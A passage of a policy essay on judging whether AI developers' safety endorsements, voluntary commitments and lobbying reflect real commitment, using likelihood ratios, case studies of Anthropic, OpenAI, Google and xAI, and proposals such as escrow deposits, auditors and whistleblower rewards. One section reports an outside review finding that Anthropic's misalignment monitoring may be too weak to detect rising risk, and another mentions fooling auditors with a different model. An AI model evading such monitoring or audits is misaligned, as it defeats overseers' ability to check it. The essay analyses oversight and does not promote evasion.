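*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provides the best measurement of whether companies kept their promises. It breaks the eight commitments of 2023 into specific criteria and scores 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The 16 include Apple, which joined the original 15 in 2024.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

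These scores reflect what companies disclosed, so they do not quite measure compliance. A company might guard its weights carefully and say nothing about it, since describing its defences could help a thief. Several of the 16 companies are also not frontier developers, so the average is a poor guide to how Google or Meta behaved. But a commitment that a company can keep or break without anyone knowing is close to cheap talk, and the low security score shows that many signatories gave outsiders nothing to check.

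Google and xAI both had visible lapses, with little consequence for either company. The signatories had promised to publish reports on significant new models, but Google took weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing it in March 2025. xAI issued a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline.

### Promises that companies rewrote

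A company can also change a promise instead of breaking it. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the pledge in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He observes that companies can withdraw from such commitments at any time with minimal immediate repercussions.

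Several of the newer safety policies include exceptions for competitive pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's softened pause policy of February 2026 has a similar exception.

The Anthropic change matters more because the original promise was one of the company's best-known claims to be different. The promise would have constrained Anthropic only when a competitor was level or ahead, since that is when stopping would have set the company back, and the revision removed it in that situation. Anthropic could fairly reply that stopping alone would not prevent the danger, but that was equally true when it made the promise in 2023.

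The revision was at least public, and it added regular risk reports, some of them open to outside review. Anthropic then delayed pretraining in November, although its weaker policy apparently did not require it to. With weaker rules, its good conduct depends more on the people in charge. Amodei still writes that if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but he does not say what evidence would persuade him.

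### An outsider reads the risk report

On 20 October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

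METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is worrying because the models' limits will not last, and the company would then have to rely on its safeguards.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but the omission gave ordinary readers too favourable a picture.

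The review also counts in Anthropic's favour. The company gave a critical outside reviewer material that made it look worse, and the criticism appeared six days before the company publicly filed its S-1. A firm concerned only with its share price would have chosen a gentler reviewer or a later date. Readers can learn a good deal about Anthropic's safeguards from the review, but they can't tell whether its rivals' are better, because METR has not examined a comparable claim by any other developer in this way.

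### The White House Accord

The developers made their latest promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Amodei says the Accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

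The Accord mainly brings in Google, Meta and SpaceX, which had offered less on their own, and gives all six companies the same deadline. Anyone will be able to see in January whether each has named an auditor. But because all six signed, signing does not help tell committed firms from uncommitted ones. The companies must also choose their auditors before the minimum standards exist.

The task force can set dates, but the Accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalties. The administration could still punish a company informally, as Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows, but Trump has given it little reason to punish a company for moving too fast. Condon quotes him as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

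Courts may eventually provide some enforcement. Wildeford notes that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If all six hire serious auditors, a developer that dismissed its auditors and then caused an accident would find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care.

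## How should an outsider weigh a particular endorsement?

An outsider can weigh an endorsement by asking how much more likely a firm committed to safety would be to make it than an uncommitted firm in the same position. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. If 90% of committed firms and 60% of uncommitted firms would call for AI rules in general, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

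Suppose the outsider starts from even odds, as if choosing a developer at random from 50 firms committed to safety and 50 that are not. If 45 of the committed firms and 30 of the others would make a general call for rules, then 45 of the 75 firms making that call are committed. Hearing it should raise the outsider's estimate that the developer is committed from 50% to 60%. If only 25 of the committed firms and 5 of the others would take an action that requires a real sacrifice, seeing a developer take it should raise the estimate from 50% to 83%. These probabilities and those below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

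Multiplying the odds by the ratio is quicker. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is committed has odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 5 turns these into 5 to 4, or 56%. Someone who starts at 80% ends at 95%. A critic and an admirer of Anthropic can therefore agree about a piece of evidence and still disagree about the company, but both should revise their estimates in the same direction.

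By the same figures, only 5 committed firms and 20 uncommitted ones would not call for rules, so if a firm stays silent, the probability that it is committed should fall from 50% to 20%. If it doesn't take the costly act, the probability should fall only to 36%, because half of committed firms wouldn't take it either.

### Repeated statements

If a developer's executives call for rules five times, all five statements may reflect a single company decision that executives should talk about safety. If every firm that makes the first statement also makes the other four, the outsider is still looking at 45 committed firms and 30 uncommitted ones, and should stay at 60%. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each statement would, in that case, wrongly raise the belief from 50% to 88%.

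The outsider should consider how likely each new statement was, given what the firm had already said. If 98% of committed firms and 95% of uncommitted ones would repeat an earlier statement, the repetition raises the probability that the firm is committed by less than one percentage point.

A repeated endorsement is better evidence of commitment when the original reason for making it may have disappeared. Suppose a new government dislikes AI regulation, and 80% of the committed firms that had called for rules keep doing so, compared with 30% of the uncommitted ones. An outsider who thought a firm was 60% likely to be committed should raise that to 80% if the firm keeps calling for rules. Altman turned against licensing in 2025, under such a government.

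A developer's actions can also share a motive. Amodei disclosed the training delay, the 14-day wait and the release pause in one essay. If all three came from a single decision to look careful, together they are hardly better evidence than the most expensive one alone.

### Questions that set the ratio

| Question | Answer that raises the ratio | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bill specific? | The firm named a bill with a text and opponents | The statement itself |
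| Was the support pivotal? | The result was in doubt and the firm could affect it | Dates, vote counts and other firms' positions |
| Does it exceed current practice? | The firm would have to start or stop doing something | The firm's published safety policies |
| Does it burden rivals more? | The firm would bear at least as much of the burden | Thresholds, exemptions and rivals' objections |
| Do private requests agree? | The firm's drafts and amendments are as strict as its essays | Released or leaked documents |
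| Can the firm withdraw? | Withdrawing would take time, money or someone else's consent | Contracts, charters and exceptions in policies |
| Who verifies? | Someone who can publish without the firm's permission | The terms of the evaluators' access |

One bad answer can cancel several good ones, so an outsider can't simply count the good ones. A firm might give pivotal support to a specific and demanding bill, but if the bill would ruin its competitors, an uncommitted firm would support it too. The questions are useful because they help the outsider estimate how many uncommitted firms would make the same endorsement.

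An outsider should compare the endorsing company with a firm that is not committed to safety but has the same customers, staff and reputation. It also helps to imagine a different company making the same endorsement. If the outsider would treat it as weaker evidence of commitment from Meta than from Anthropic, the reason should be a difference in what each company gave up by making it, not how much the outsider likes each company.

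### Three acts by Anthropic

The table applies the method to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025, Amodei's essay of September 2026 and the six-week training delay. The essay has two rows because calling for pacing was a much smaller sacrifice than promising to admit embedded evaluators.

| Act | Committed firms that would do it | Uncommitted firms that would do it | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from 50% |
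|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 endorsement | 80% | 30–60% | 1.3–2.7 | 57–73% |
| Essay, call for pacing only | 80% | 50–70% | 1.1–1.6 | 53–62% |
| Essay, including the evaluator promise | 50% | 20–40% | 1.25–2.5 | 56–71% |
| Training delay | 40–50% | 10–30% | 1.3–5 | 57–83% |

SB 53 was a specific bill, but it mostly required what Anthropic already did. The range depends on how many uncommitted firms would have endorsed a bill that was so easy to comply with. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did not endorse it before it passed. If all five were uncommitted and each had a 60% chance of endorsing it, the chance that none would was 1%. If each had a 30% chance, it was 17%. The lack of endorsements therefore favours the 30% figure, although the companies may have influenced one another. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so an uncommitted firm in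 its position would have gained more from endorsing the bill than Meta would.

Amodei's account of the bill, which 凤凰网 published in full, contains evidence for both sides. He says the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would be "at least neutral". If so, Anthropic's support was not enough to carry the bill, and endorsing it was less risky. But he also says Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the bill's inputs. That draft, if published with its date, would be good evidence that the company had privately asked for more than it got. It might justify cutting the figure for uncommitted firms to 20%, which would raise the belief to 80%.

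An outsider can also compare the endorsement with what the company asked for later. Anthropic wrote in the endorsement that regulators should be able to update the rules as AI advances. According to Nat Purser's reading, the federal draft that leaked a year later would not have let regulators update evaluator standards.

A firm with no commitment to safety would still have had several reasons to publish something like the September essay. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning that race at the time, and the leader benefits if every firm slows down equally and it stays ahead. The promise about evaluators is better evidence of commitment because a firm with much to hide would not want them in its offices.

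The leaked draft then counts against the essay. I assume that 30% of committed firms would let such a weak draft reach Congress, through haste or poor control, compared with 45% of uncommitted ones. That ratio of two thirds lowers the range for the whole essay from 56–71% to 45–63%. Mowshowitz would presumably choose a lower ratio, since he argues that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. I chose two thirds because the draft was unfinished and the company soon disowned its broadest clause.

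The training delay has the widest range because its weight depends heavily on facts that only Anthropic and its evaluators know. It belongs at the top of the range if the training run was ready in November and the company lost part of its lead by waiting, and at the bottom if its computers had other work to do and it wanted to look careful. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the delay ends in January, about when the new Congress takes its seats. If Anthropic's own progress slips by only the two to three days that Lifland estimates for dangerous capabilities, the company gave up far less than six weeks of its lead.

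Even among committed firms, I assume at most half would delay alone, since many would fear being replaced by a less careful rival. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the same post, illustrates this fear with rough numbers: a firm might think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the firm leads, but only 60% if a rival does. A firm that believed this would still be committed to safety, even if it were wrong about itself.

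Anthropic's earlier training schedule could narrow the range considerably. If the run was always scheduled to start in January, Anthropic presented a routine gap as a sacrifice. Perhaps 10% of committed firms would do that, compared with 40% of uncommitted ones, so the estimated probability that Anthropic is committed should fall to 20%.

An outsider who multiplied the highest ratios for the endorsement, the whole essay and the delay, then allowed for the leaked draft, would be 96% sure that Anthropic is committed. With the lowest ratios, they would be 60% sure. Both figures are too high if the company did all three things partly to protect its reputation for caution.

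### How could a developer make its support more credible?

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sets a demanding standard. Outsiders should be confident that a developer's statements about risk are complete and accurate, and that they would see warning signs early enough to act if the developer came to intend harm. Developers that support regulation could move towards this standard in several ways.

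A developer could publish every bill draft, amendment and other lobbying request it gives lawmakers. Amodei says Anthropic advocates the same things in private as it does in what it publishes, and this would let outsiders check. It would weaken the company's bargaining position, because opponents could treat each published concession as the starting point for the next one. Congressional offices might also stop asking for its help if they wanted their discussions kept private. But publication would hurt a firm most if it asked for milder rules in private than in public, so uncommitted firms would have more reason to avoid it.

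In December, Amodei took a step toward committing Anthropic to positions in advance. He wrote that the company would support bills, or propose changes to them, roughly according to how well they fit the ideas in his second essay. But he also said that it might adjust its framework and might disagree about how to put the ideas into practice, which leaves it a lot of discretion. A firmer promise would be to endorse, within 30 days of its introduction, any federal bill that requires audits and embedded evaluators and leaves stronger state laws in place. The company would then lose influence over the details, since a sponsor who is sure of its endorsement has little reason to accept its amendments. It might also have to endorse a bill with a serious unforeseen flaw.

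**Binding contracts and charter terms.** Patell and Guest discuss an escrow in which a country would deposit assets and get them back only if it kept a promise of restraint. They worry that a country with overwhelming power might escape any penalty. A company is easier to bind because courts can enforce a contract against it.

Suppose a developer promises to let evaluators publish their findings for five years, and deposits $5 billion with an independent trustee as security. If breaking the promise would earn it $2 billion and the chance of being caught is 50%, it would forfeit $2.5 billion on average, so it has no financial reason to cheat. A firm that keeps its promise gets the deposit back, so its main cost is the extra return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If that is six percentage points a year, the deposit costs $300 million a year. The firm also risks losing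 the deposit if the trustee wrongly decides that it broke its promise. And the deposit might have to grow, because $5 billion may not deter a company whose profits have increased tenfold.

A company's charter could require an independent body's consent before the company releases a model that its evaluators consider unsafe. The company would lose the freedom to act quickly, and investors might pay less for its shares. If its founders could change the charter by themselves, the requirement would be little better than a promise. Requiring six months' public notice before any change would at least give lawmakers time to respond. Brundage acknowledges that developers may find some ways of binding themselves unacceptable because they would lose too much flexibility.

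**Outside verification.** Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a developer's claims without publishing all the evidence, which would protect its trade secrets and security. The developer would still have to trust the auditors with that evidence, but it could limit the risk by sharing a little at a time and waiting for rivals to do the same. If the law required all developers to share, none would be disadvantaged by sharing alone, but outsiders could no longer learn anything from a developer's decision to share.

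A company can also deceive its auditors, for example by showing them a different model from the one it uses. Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reminder that even cars are hard to verify. He proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, as the SEC does for financial fraud. Suppose 100 employees know that a training pause is fake, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one reports it. If a reward raises each employee's chance to 3%, that figure rises to 95%. The developer would have to accept some false reports and the risk that an employee reveals real secrets.

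Brundage also recommends trials like the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. A developer could run a similar trial of its 14-day wait. A few employees would secretly break the rule by using a new model for capabilities research, and the company would publish whether the evaluators noticed. The trial would take little staff time, but a failure would embarrass the company.

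### Should legislators judge the rule and ignore the motive?

When legislators can assess a bill for themselves, they should judge it on its merits. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in November, but rejects his view that pausing AI would be undesirable. He reached both conclusions without having to decide whether Amodei was sincere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the leaked draft the same way. He thought it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden state laws, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

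Legislators often depend on developers for facts they cannot check. Amodei asks critics not to dismiss Anthropic's objections to a bill by reflex, because he argues that the company has learned from training and releasing many models how a rule might backfire in practice. That request is reasonable, but a firm with no commitment to safety could make the same claim about any clause that would cost it money.

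Suppose a developer warns that a clause will backfire, and the legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. A committed firm would give the warning in 70% of the cases where it is true and 10% of those where it is false. An uncommitted firm dislikes the clause and would always give it. If the legislator is 60% sure that the firm is committed, the warning should raise her estimate to 64%, or to 75% if she is 83% sure. Her confidence in the firm's motive therefore affects how much weight she gives its testimony, but she still has to judge the rest of the bill herself.

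### Does distrust punish honest firms?

If outsiders dismiss every endorsement, a committed firm has less reason to make an expensive one. In the earlier example of a strict bill, compliance would cost a committed firm $100 million and an uncommitted one $200 million, and being believed is worth $40 million. If an endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by 30 percentage points, it costs the committed firm $30 million on average and the uncommitted one $60 million, so only the committed firm endorses. If cynicism cuts the benefit of being believed to $20 million, neither firm endorses, and outsiders can no longer use endorsements to tell the two apart.

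Amodei describes how such rewards can work. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If recruits thought every safety practice was for show, they would have no reason to choose Anthropic for its practices, and its rivals would feel less pressure to copy them. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

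Giving every endorsement full credit would be no better, because firms could then earn it with a general call for rules. Weighing each endorsement by its likelihood ratio avoids both mistakes. With the figures used at the start, an outsider would raise their belief that a firm is committed to safety by 10 percentage points for the general call and by 33 for the costly act, so the firm would still gain by doing more.

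Outsiders also have to revise the ratio as a practice spreads. A promise to admit embedded evaluators was better evidence of commitment when only Anthropic had made it than after OpenAI did the same. If every developer eventually admits evaluators, outsiders will learn nothing about a firm's motives from the evaluators' presence, but they will know much more about what all the firms are doing.
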